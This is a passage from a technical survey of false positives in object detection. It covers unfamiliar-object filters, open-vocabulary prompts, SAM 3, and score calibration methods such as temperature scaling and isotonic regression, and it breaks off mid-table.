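The KNN filter is also most likely to reject familiar objects when they look unusual. PASCAL VOC contains birds of rare shapes and colours, and Wu and colleagues found that the filter scored some of them as less familiar than most of the truly unfamiliar objects. The 5 per cent of familiar objects that a filter rejects are therefore not a random sample.

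This affects the best result in the table, the 80 detections left after fine-tuning and filtering. That is 60 per cent of 133, which matches the FPR95 that Wu and colleagues report when they exclude atypical familiar objects. With those objects included, FPR95 is 70 per cent, and about 93 detections would remain. To leave only 80, the filter would have to reject more than 5 per cent of all familiar objects, and the extra losses would be mainly among the atypical ones.

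### Reporting an object as unknown

Fine-tuning on lookalikes teaches a detector to ignore them. That suits a security camera used only to detect intruders, but a car should still brake for a sheep, even if its detector has no sheep class. Open-set detectors try to report objects outside their trained classes as "unknown" instead of ignoring them.

Ordinary scores barely distinguish an unfamiliar object from empty background. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) measured the gap between two sets of scores as how far one set would have to move to match the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a version of DETR, the gap was 0.53 between familiar objects and background but only 0.13 between unfamiliar objects and background.

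Zhang and colleagues added a small model that estimates objectness from the detection's confidence, the size and position of its box, and the average strength of its active features. They trained it in minutes on about 500 images with both familiar and unfamiliar objects labelled. The gap between unfamiliar objects and background rose to 0.54. Boxes with high objectness and low confidence then count as unknown objects.

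Adding an "unknown" label introduces its own false positives. The method in *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) correctly marked a giraffe as unknown where other detectors reported a cow, sheep, dog or horse. In other images it reported unknown objects where there was nothing.

It is also hard to define what such a detector should find. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, see a fundamental problem in allowing an unlimited variety of unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues met a version of this problem when they relabelled a test set and found it unclear whether each piece of vegetable in a soup was an object. They removed such images, along with others too unclear to label, including one in which a supposed cat might have been a fur coat. Their cleaner test set therefore contains few of the ambiguous inputs on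 which a detector most needs to indicate uncertainty.

### Comparing a box with similar boxes

Lee and colleagues' own filter, PLUM, treats each detection as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the box contains a familiar object. It takes features from inside the box at the end of the backbone and measures their distance from the average features of each training class. It then ranks the detection against familiar detections of similar size that also touch, or also don't touch, the edge of the image. With n of these reference boxes,

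rank = (1 + number of reference boxes that fit no better) / (n + 1).

If one of 999 reference boxes fits as badly as the new one, the rank is 2/1,000 = 0.002. A giraffe that Faster R-CNN had labelled "horse" with a score of 0.96 received that rank, while a real horse received a rank of 0.92. The filter rejects any box with a rank below 0.05.

Grouping the boxes matters because small or cut-off objects look less typical even when they are familiar. With a single comparison group, the share of familiar boxes rejected on PASCAL VOC ranged from almost none to 20 per cent, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. On BDD-100K the highest share was 37 per cent. PLUM reduced the highest share to 7.5 per cent on PASCAL VOC and 5.8 per cent on BDD-100K.

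In theory, PLUM wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of familiar boxes in every group. This holds if new familiar boxes are exchangeable with the reference boxes, which roughly means they come from the same conditions. PLUM takes its references from the training images, and the tests used new images from the same datasets. A camera that switches to infrared at night would break the assumption, and PLUM could reject many real people. Recording new reference boxes at night might restore the guarantee, but someone would have to confirm that those boxes contained familiar objects.

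### Checking the label with SAM 3

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) checks each detection with SAM 3, a much larger model that finds objects matching a text prompt. If the detector reports two cars and a cow, the method prompts SAM 3 once with "car" and once with "cow". It keeps a detection if SAM 3 returns a sufficiently confident box for the same class that overlaps the detection with an IoU of at least 0.2. If the "cow" is really an elephant, SAM 3 should return no cow there, and the method rejects the detection.

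An earlier method, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting*, removes the object from the picture and has an image generator fill the gap with an object of the class the detector reported. If the new image differs greatly from the original, this suggests that the label was wrong.

The table shows FPR95, in per cent, for Deformable DETR detectors. Each column heading lists the training set, then the source of the unfamiliar images.

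| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD, COCO | BDD, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 94.7 | 94.5 | 54.1 | 46.9 |
| PLUM | 43.2 | 25.6 | 37.3 | 19.3 |
| Inpainting | 25.4 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 6.6 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The first two rows come from Lee and colleagues and the last two from Görnhardt and colleagues. Görnhardt and colleagues used only the first 200 or 400 images of each set, so small differences mean little. SAM3-O2D2 does much better than PLUM in three of the four columns. Its weakest result, 16.5 per cent, may be partly due to the faults in the test set. Görnhardt and colleagues found a clearly visible bottle in one of the "unfamiliar" images, and both models had correctly reported it.

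Unlike real streets, the standard sets never mix familiar and unfamiliar objects in one image. When Görnhardt and colleagues allowed both in the same image, FPR95 rose to 16.2 per cent for SAM3-O2D2 and 51.2 per cent for inpainting. The check also did worse in conditions that are hard for detectors. In the PASCAL VOC and COCO test, FPR95 was 10.8 per cent for dark objects against 6.5 per cent for bright ones, and 21.7 per cent for small objects against 3.7 per cent for large ones.

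SAM3-O2D2 seems to reject few real objects. At the setting that rejects 5 per cent of detections in familiar images, the detector's own mistakes, such as wrong labels or boxes containing no object, made up 4.73 percentage points. Real objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm made up the other 0.27. The method therefore also removes ordinary false positives, although these removals count against it in FPR95. It adds about a tenth of a second per image to the detector's running time on a data-centre GPU.

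PLUM depends on reference boxes from the right conditions, while SAM3-O2D2 depends on SAM 3 interpreting the class name correctly and not repeating the detector's mistake. SAM 3 confirmed a pineapple as a "potted plant" and failed to confirm an armchair as a "chair". A coat in silhouette might mislead both the detector and SAM 3. The check also depends on SAM 3 returning nothing when the prompt names an object that isn't there.

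## Detectors that search for whatever they are asked to find

SAM 3, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World are open-vocabulary detectors, which have no fixed list of classes and search for whatever a user names. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) defines such a detector as one that takes an image and a text prompt and gives each detection a text label. A rescue team can search for a red rucksack without training a new model. But most images in a search don't contain the object, so it matters what the detector returns when the object is absent.

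### Matching regions to words

A text encoder turns each name in the prompt into a list of numbers, and the image network produces a list of the same length for each candidate region. In a typical design, the name's list replaces the fixed weights that other detectors use to calculate a class's logit, so a region whose list matches the name's more closely gets a higher logit for that name.

Suppose a user enters only "person" for a picture of a forest floor with nobody in it:

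| Region | Logit for "person" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket on the ground | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Tree stump | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Leaves | −5.0 | 0.01 |

None of the names in the prompt matches the jacket well, but at a threshold of 0.25 the detector reports it as a person. If the prompt had also included "clothes", the detector might have given the jacket a score of 0.80 for "clothes" and labeled it correctly.

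The detector can give every region a low score, so a prompt for an absent object need not produce a false positive. But it has to learn to score poor matches low, and captions, a common source of training data, mostly name things that are in the picture. Long prompts can lead to more false positives. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) notes that individual words in a detailed description can each produce false boxes.

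### Searching for people in empty forests

*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* measured how much the other names in a prompt affect a detector's output. The table shows the number of false "person" detections in 4,400 forest images without people, at a threshold of 0.25. The longer prompt added clothes, hat, shoes, gloves and bag.

| Detector | "Person" only | Longer prompt | Fine-tuned, "person" only | Fine-tuned, longer prompt |
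|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 3,977 | 1,467 | 5,172 | 301 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 2,642 | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| GLIP | 89,942 | 91,457 | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 | 216 | 216 |

The fine-tuning used forest images, always with the longer prompt. It greatly reduced Grounding DINO's false positives with that prompt but increased them when the user asked only for a person.

One explanation is that the extra names let the detector assign weak matches to other labels, such as "clothes" for the jacket. This fits Grounding DINO's results, where false positives on belongings fell from 2,936 to 983 with the longer prompt. But the fine-tuned GLIP produced about 25,000 fewer false positives, and only about 4,000 of that drop was on belongings, so relabelling can't be the whole explanation.

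OWLv2's zeros may partly reflect its generally low scores. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best threshold for detecting flowers on cowpea plants was 0.10 for OWLv2 and 0.30 for Grounding DINO, so a threshold of 0.25 is probably stricter for OWLv2 than for Grounding DINO.

### How a missing name changes the features

OWLv2 processes the image and the words separately and compares them only at the end. Grounding DINO first mixes the words into the image features, so the prompt affects both which labels are available and what the network computes about each region.

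Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, give the example of a vase that Grounding DINO reported as a bowl, with a score of 0.294, when the prompt included "bowl" but not "vase". Each region takes in information from the words of the prompt through attention weights that add up to 1. If new words receive a share m of the attention, then in a single attention step

new text information = (1 − m) × information from the old words + m × information from the new words.

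If "bowl" is the only word, all the text information mixed into the vase's features comes from "bowl". If "vase" is added and receives 70 per cent of the attention, only 30 per cent comes from "bowl". Whether the bowl score then falls depends on what information "vase" adds, as well as its share of the attention.

Zhang and colleagues prompted Grounding DINO with eight of COCO's 80 classes. For every 100 objects from the other classes, the detector reported about 52 as one of the eight. They then added names for things in the scene, proposed by a separate image model, to the prompt, but still allowed the detector to report only the original eight classes. The figure fell to about 10. Since the detector couldn't use the new names as labels, adding them must have lowered the figure by changing the detector's features.

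The added words had to be relevant to the image to help much. Adding names of objects in the image raised average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by 12.4 points, while adding the same number of names of absent objects raised it by 0.65 points. Zhang and colleagues also adapted extra tokens with no object meaning from earlier work on absent-object prompts, but these reduced the mislabelled objects only to about 25 per 100.

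These counts include detections with scores as low as 0.05, so an operator with a higher threshold would see fewer errors. Adding the names of related kinds of train can also lower the score of a real train, and when the prompt already contained all 80 classes, further names reduced AP by 2.3 points.

### The empty prompt

Lundqvist and colleagues used a simpler remedy with YOLO-World. They added an empty string to the prompt as an extra class and treated it as background. The text encoder turns even an empty string into a list of numbers, so every region gets a score for it. If the detector gives each region only its best label, the result might look like this:

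| Region | "Flower" | Empty string | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.60 | 0.15 | Reported as a flower |
| Green calyx under a flower | 0.18 | 0.25 | Discarded |
| Pale leaf edge | 0.30 | 0.25 | False positive |

The empty string does the job of the background class in Faster R-CNN. It removes weak matches, but a strong lookalike still gets through.

If the empty string scored 0.25 everywhere, adding it would have the same effect as setting a threshold of 0.25. Adding it can work better than a threshold only if the empty string tends to score higher on clutter than on flowers.

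Lundqvist and colleagues report that YOLO-World produced substantially more false positives without the empty string, especially in cluttered scenes where calyces and leaf edges weakly matched the prompt. They give no counts, and all their published YOLO-World results include the empty string, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The large gains in the study come from rewording the prompt. On 500 computer-generated images, YOLO-World's AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.141 with the prompt "a flower". A longer prompt that gave the colour and species and ended with "not a bud, not the green calyx, not a leaf" raised it to 0.433, and adding a bouquet emoji raised it to 0.498. On 268 real photographs, the same changes raised AP from 0.061 to 0.299 and then 0.374.

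Rewording a prompt can also make an existing threshold useless. Lundqvist and colleagues note that the same object may score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another.

### SAM 3's presence head

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, separate the question of whether the named object is in the image from the question of where it is. The first depends on the whole scene, while the second depends on local detail, and they argue that asking each candidate box to answer both makes it worse at finding the object. SAM 3 therefore has a presence head, a part of the network that produces one score for the whole image. The final score for each box is

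P(object is in the image) × P(box matches, if the object is in the image).

Suppose a coat in a corridor gets a box score of 0.80 for "person". If nobody is in the corridor, the presence score might be 0.05, and the coat's final score is then 0.04. If a real person is standing further down the corridor, the presence score might be 0.98, and the coat's final score is then 0.78. The presence head therefore does little to lower a lookalike's score when the real object is also in view. This may be one reason SAM 3 was less reliable for checking another detector's labels in images that mixed familiar and unfamiliar objects.

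The presence head learns from every image and phrase, but the box scores learn only from images that contain the named object. Training the box scores on the other images too gave slightly worse results.

The second change added hard negatives to the training data. These are phrases that don't apply to the image but for which an earlier version of SAM 3 had marked an object. The method resembles hard-negative mining, with phrases instead of background regions.

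Carion and colleagues measured both changes on a benchmark with many prompts for objects that are not in the image, counting only detections that scored above 0.5. Presence accuracy is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Localisation is an F1 score for images that contain the object, and the overall score is roughly the product of the two.

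| Version | Presence accuracy | Localisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence head | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| With presence head | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| No hard negatives | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 hard negatives per image | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 30 hard negatives per image | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The first two rows come from different training runs than the last three, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, hard negatives produced a much larger gain than the presence head, and most of that gain came from the first five per image. The presence head improved the yes-or-no answers but slightly worsened localisation.

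If half the phrases apply to their images and both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.44 would mean that 28 per cent of the answers are wrong, and 0.68 would mean 16 per cent. A more fully trained SAM 3 reached 0.82, or 9 per cent wrong answers, and people reached 0.94, or 3 per cent.

Ordinary benchmarks show little of this difference between detectors. The smallest Grounding DINO has an AP of 45.7 on COCO, not far below SAM 3's 56.4, but on the new benchmark its overall score for boxes is 3.4, compared with 55.7 for SAM 3. The new benchmark favours SAM 3 because it resembles the model's training data. Carion and colleagues also warn that, without fine-tuning, SAM 3 does poorly on specialised concepts in unusual kinds of images, such as thermal ones.

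A user can correct SAM 3 by drawing a box around a false positive and marking it as a negative example. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) also uses negative visual examples, which can help when a lookalike is hard to describe in words.

### Vision-language models that describe absent objects

General vision-language models, such as GPT and Gemini, give text answers to questions about images. Researchers call it object hallucination when these models describe an object that isn't in the image.

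A detector's prompt can contain another model's error. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that uses a vision-language model to name a target and YOLO-World to locate it, so that the robot can walk to it. If the vision-language model names a chair that isn't there, YOLO-World still has to search for it.

How often models make this error depends heavily on how researchers test them. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, analysed captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, wrote for 5,000 COCO images. Just under 16 per cent of the object mentions counted as hallucinations. The true share may be lower, because COCO's annotators missed many objects. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) adds that a caption can mention an object without asserting that it is present.

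*DASH* (2025) searches for images that lead a model to confirm an absent object, using OWLv2 to check that the object is absent. In a manual check of images found for the model PaliGemma, 5.2 per cent contained the object and 7.8 per cent were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real. Because *DASH* looks for failures, it can't show how common they are in ordinary use. Neither study gives a rate for the leading models of late 2026.

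Naming more objects in the prompt helped Grounding DINO, but it can make a vision-language model worse. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write out bounding boxes for eight classes. When the prompt listed all 80 COCO classes but still allowed only those eight as answers, the model's F1 score fell from 37.5 to 28.3.

### What Humanity's First Exam measures

Newer models still make mistakes on simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, 316 of them with images. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting (23 per cent). Raising the reasoning effort of one model,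 Gemini 4 Carbon, from low to high improved its consistency by 42 points on mathematical tasks but only 3 points on visual ones.

The 73 per cent is a share of the errors, not of all answers. Across all 18 models, about 9 per cent of answers were wrong, so visual mistakes affected about 7 per cent of answers. The 7 per cent figure can't be applied to ordinary photographs, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, and much of the image set is AI-generated.

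The exam also doesn't measure detection. The models return text, without boxes or confidence scores, and counting keys on a ring is a different task from deciding whether a dark shape is a person. The most relevant result is that in 8 per cent of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. It likewise describes its test as covering a prerequisite for reliable visual assistance, not the reliability of a whole system.

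There is little evidence on whether current models would decline to answer if told that they may. Kelly and colleagues used no system prompt (standing instructions), which could have given that permission, and the models declined to give a definite answer in only 4 per cent of the wrong responses. They expressed doubt more often. Anthropic's models hedged in 39 per cent of their wrong responses, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so a user can't tell from these figures whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

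## Calibration: making scores match how often detections are right

An operator who sees a score of 0.90 may assume that such detections are right nine times out of ten. Calibration is how closely a detector's scores match how often its detections are right, and the word also refers to the methods for improving that match. Rescaling the scores using a few thousand labelled images often works very well on similar images. It is less reliable in new conditions, and it can't distinguish a false positive from a correct detection with the same score.

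### Measuring the gap between scores and outcomes

Küppers and colleagues define a detector as calibrated when its scores match its precision, so 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.90 should be correct. They use precision because a missed object has no score to compare.

Their measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It sorts detections into bins by score, for example ten bins that are each 0.1 wide, and averages the gaps:

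D-ECE = sum over bins of (detections in the bin / all detections) × |average score − precision|.

Take 100 detections that average 0.90, of which 60 are right, and another 100 that average 0.50, of which 40 are right:

D-ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.40| = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

The average understates the gap among the confident detections, which is 0.30. For applications where large errors have serious consequences, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

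A low D-ECE doesn't make a detector useful. Exactly half of the detector's 200 detections are right, so giving them all a score of 0.50 would bring its D-ECE to zero. But the scores would no longer help anyone choose between detections.

D-ECE also depends on how many low-scoring detections it includes. If the same detector returned another 9,800 boxes with an average score of 0.01, and 98 of them were right, its D-ECE would fall from 0.20 to 0.004, even though its confident detections would be no more reliable. Researchers therefore usually ignore scores below 0.30, but a fixed cut-off favours some detectors over others. When Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

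Missing labels also distort measurements of calibration. Penquitt and colleagues found many unlabelled objects in COCO, and a correct detection of one of these counts as an error. Scores fitted to such labels will therefore be slightly too low.

D-ECE also does not account for objects that the detector misses. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) proposes an error measure that is averaged over real objects and gives each missed object the maximum penalty. This measure is less suited to studying false alarms because an image without objects adds nothing to the average.

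### Scores that reflect how well the box fits

D-ECE treats a detection as simply right or wrong. Localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) also takes account of the box. In each bin it compares the average score with

precision × average IoU of the true positives,

and it averages the result over classes, so that common classes don't dominate. Kuzucu and colleagues proposed a variant, LaECE0, which counts any overlap with an object of the right class and compares the average score with the average IoU of all detections in the bin. A detection that overlaps no such object counts as an IoU of 0.

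They illustrate the difference with two detected cars, one with an IoU of 0.74 and the other with an IoU of 0.48. Each measure implies a different ideal score:

| Measure | Ideal score at IoU 0.74 | Ideal score at IoU 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE0 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

LaECE0 avoids the sudden jump at an IoU of 0.5, which is helpful if a robot has to account for how accurate the box is. For an alarm, the resulting scores can be confusing. A score of 0.48 might mean a loose box around an obvious person, or a smudge that has a 60 per cent chance of being a person and a box with an IoU of 0.80 if it is one (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). A guard who wants to know whether anyone is there needs scores calibrated for D-ECE.

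Improving one calibration measure can worsen another. On COCO, Kuzucu and colleagues reduced D-ECE from 12.8 to 1.3 with a correction designed for it, but LaECE rose from 13.2 to 15.7 (both errors are multiplied by 100). A correction designed for LaECE reduced it to 8.9, but reduced D-ECE only to 10.2.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Post-hoc calibration changes only the scores of a trained detector. An engineer runs the detector on labelled images not used for training, marks each detection as right or wrong, and fits a function that converts each score into an estimate of the probability that the detection is right. The deployed system then applies that function to the score of every new detection.

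Temperature scaling divides each logit by a number T and converts the result back into a score:

new score = sigmoid(logit / T).

The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled detections. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so T doesn't change it. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) traces the method to work on overconfident image classifiers, which produce one prediction per image.

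Platt scaling adds a shift:

new score = sigmoid(a × logit + b).

The number a stretches or compresses the logits, as temperature does, and b raises or lowers all of them.

Isotonic regression finds the new scores that are closest to the outcomes while never decreasing as the original score rises. It doesn't assume a particular curve. For example, four equal groups of detections might have scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, with 40, 55, 45 and 60 per cent of them right. The third group has a higher score than the second but is right less often, so the method pools the two and gives both a score of 0.50. The new scores are 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60.

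The next table applies each method to the example with a D-ECE of 0.20, assuming that every detection has its group's average score.

| Method | 0.90 becomes | 0.50 becomes | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Temperature, T = 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Platt, a = 0.37, b = −0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Isotonic | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Temperature scaling can't correct the second group because it leaves scores of 0.5 unchanged. The shift b in Platt scaling makes a similar difference on real detections. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the formula on COCO, D-ECE was 10.0 without b and 2.4 with it.

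Most of a detector's raw boxes have low scores, and they would dominate the fit of a calibration function. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore discard boxes below a score threshold and fit a separate function to the remaining boxes in each class. They then choose a new operating threshold for the rescaled scores. Both thresholds are set by minimising the LRP error, which counts false positives, misses and badly placed boxes.

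Fitting a separate calibrator for each class requires enough examples of each. In LVIS, a dataset with about a thousand classes, some classes had only one object in the images used for fitting. Isotonic regression reduced one detector's LaECE0 from 25.2 to 17.1 on LVIS, whereas on COCO it brought LaECE0 below 9 for all 14 detectors tested.

### Calibrating during training

Another approach is to add a calibration term to the training loss. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, write it as

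total loss = detection loss + λ × average of |score − target|,

where the target measures how well the box matches a real object and is 0 if there is no match. The number λ sets the weight of the new term.

The form of the penalty matters. For a smudge that is a person 60 per cent of the time, with targets of 1 and 0, the average value of |score − target| is

0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p = 0.6 − 0.2p.

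The calibration term is lowest at p = 1, not at the calibrated score of 0.6, so on its own it would push the score of an ambiguous region to an extreme. The ordinary detection loss counteracts this pull.

*Beyond Classification* (2023) penalises an estimate of the calibration error itself. A binned error is hard to train on because it jumps when a detection moves from one bin to the next, so the method replaces the bins with a smooth weighting of detections that have similar scores. *Cal-DETR* (2023), designed for transformer detectors, reports lower calibration errors than temperature scaling and earlier training-time methods, on ordinary street scenes and in fog.

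Training-time methods need no extra step when the detector is in use. But they require retraining the detector, which is expensive and may be impossible for a customer who has bought a finished product.

### How Kuzucu and colleagues changed the comparison

By 2024, several papers had reported that training-time calibration worked better than post-hoc calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues found that the comparisons were unfair. Researchers had tested detectors on COCO but fitted the post-hoc methods on Objects365, a different collection of photographs. They had also used temperature scaling as the only post-hoc method.

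Kuzucu and colleagues split COCO's 5,000 validation images in half, fitted the corrections on one half and tested them on the other. The table gives Deformable DETR's results for detections that scored at least 0.30.

| Method | Images used for fitting | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | None | 12.8 |
| Cal-DETR, the best training-time method | None | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 |
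| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 |
| Platt scaling | COCO | 0.9 |

The same method therefore made the scores worse when fitted on one dataset and almost removed the error when fitted on the other. Average precision stayed at 44.1 in both cases. The cut-off of 0.30 had also helped Cal-DETR, which beat temperature scaling at that cut-off but did worse at all others.

Inadequate training explained some of the earlier results on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Researchers had trained Deformable DETR on it for as many passes through the data as on COCO, although Cityscapes has only about a fortieth as many images. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained for four times as long and used larger images, D-ECE fell from 13.8 to 2.9 for the detector without special calibration and from 8.4 to 4.0 for Cal-DETR, leaving the ordinary detector slightly better calibrated.

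Isotonic regression also worked on other designs. Across 14 detectors, including Faster R-CNN and Grounding DINO, it reduced LaECE0 from 10.6–34.4 to 6.7–8.9 with almost no change in accuracy. For an open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO, the correction probably applies only to the prompt used for fitting, since rewording a prompt can change an object's score considerably.

The post-hoc methods may have had an advantage, because they used 2,500 labelled images that closely matched the test images. An operator with a new camera may have no such images. An engineer can also combine the two approaches by rescaling the scores of a detector trained with a calibration loss.

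Later work by Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), *Query2Uncertainty*, supports the main finding. They tested a detector that finds objects in three dimensions from a car's six cameras. Its D-ECE was 8.6 without calibration, 9.3 with Cal-DETR and 3.0 with isotonic regression fitted separately for each class. They note that Cal-DETR was designed for two-dimensional detection, which may explain why it didn't help.

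### Fog, night and unfamiliar photographs

A correction fitted on one set of images assumes that detections with a given score will be right just as often on the images the detector sees in use. Kuzucu and colleagues tested this by fitting corrections on ordinary COCO and Cityscapes images and applying them to other images. These came from corrupted sets, which have added noise, blur and similar faults; Foggy Cityscapes, which has simulated fog; and Obj45K, which has 45,000 photographs from Objects365 that show COCO's classes. The numbers are LaECE0 for Deformable DETR.

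| Test images | Uncalibrated | Cal-DETR | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

In fog, isotonic regression still removed 8.5 points of error, compared with 11.3 on clear images. On Obj45K it slightly increased the error, although LaACE0, which measures the gap between score and IoU for each detection separately, improved from 35.8 to 33.3. Kuzucu and colleagues regard the weak result on Obj45K as an expected drawback of post-hoc methods under a large shift, but Cal-DETR did worse on LaECE0 without post-hoc fitting.

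The fog result is less reassuring than it looks. The foggy images show the same streets as the clear ones and differ only in visibility, whereas Obj45K has different scenes. And the detector got much worse in fog, with its LRP error rising from about 57 to 69. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, also conclude from these results that recalibration can correct the scores while accuracy still falls.

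Calibration can fail even if the camera and the light stay the same, because precision also depends on how common people are. Suppose 90 of every 100 detections scored 0.90 on a street are people. In a yard with as many lookalikes but a tenth as many people, only 9 of every 19 detections with that score would be people, or 47 per cent. Subtracting 2.3 from every logit would correct this, but the operator would have to know how much rarer people are in the yard.

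In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, the corrections were less effective under simulated weather and sensor faults, but they still helped. The table shows D-ECE for the camera-based detector, averaged over classes and thresholds.

| Method | Ordinary images | Weather and sensor faults |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Isotonic, one function for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Isotonic, one function per class | 3.0 | 7.4 |
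| Isotonic per class, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 |

The last row is the paper's own method. It estimates how typical a detection's features are of correct detections in the training data and uses this estimate along with the score, so it can lower the score further when an object looks unfamiliar. The gain was small for simulated faults and larger for a change of city. For a detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, the D-ECE was 5.1 with ordinary isotonic regression and 3.6 with the adjusted version.

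Night doesn't affect all detectors equally. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and measured their calibration errors, without rescaling, on real images from other conditions:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
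| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

DETR's results are probably weak evidence about its design, because this version performed poorly even in clear weather. Its average precision there was 0.28 at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m. Faster R-CNN's precision on cars fell from 0.48 in clear daylight to 0.18 at night, which fits the expected overconfidence.

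YOLO11m's calibration error fell slightly at night, although its average precision dropped by more than half. For people, precision hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.74, while recall fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Most of the extra errors were misses, which calibration error doesn't count, and this may explain why it didn't rise. A large number of low-scoring boxes could also keep calibration error small, as in the example with 9,800 weak detections.

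The overall figure can also hide failures in rare classes. YOLO11m's precision on trucks fell from 0.67 to 0.13 at night, but the night images contained only 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars, so the truck detections had little effect on the average.

Without labels from the new conditions, an engineer cannot directly check the scores. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across different settings, notes that calibration can worsen even when a method successfully adapts the features. Some of these methods retrain the detector on its own confident detections, treating them as labels. If the detector confidently reports a coat as a person, this retraining can reinforce the error.

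### Tiny figures and the definition of "right"

Every measure so far relies on IoU to decide whether a detection is right. Zhang and Su argue that IoU is the wrong test for very small objects. In the infrared drone images they studied, the smallest people are about 4 by 12 pixels. A box of that size that is off by 2 pixels horizontally and 1 vertically has an IoU of only 0.30 and counts as a false positive. The same shift on a box of 32 by 96 pixels gives an IoU of 0.87. A calibration loss based on IoU therefore trains the detector to give low scores to people who appear very small, even when it has found them.

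Zhang and Su replace IoU with the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD). Despite its name, it is a measure of similarity. For two boxes of the same size,

NWD = e^(−d / 15.6),

where d is the distance between their centres in pixels and 15.6 is the typical object size in the dataset. The small shift gives 0.87 whatever the size of the box. Among detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to confuse the match, 84 per cent had an NWD above 0.5.

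That threshold is very lenient for the smallest figures. A box 10 pixels to one side of a person 4 pixels wide doesn't touch the person, yet its NWD is 0.53.

To avoid relying on either definition, Zhang and Su also tested whether the centre of the box was within 3 pixels of the person's centre. The table gives the average gap between score and target for images where people stood out least from the background. Unlike D-ECE, this measure takes the gap for each detection separately, without bins.

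| Training | IoU target | NWD target | Centre within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration loss | 0.069 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| Calibration loss using IoU | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
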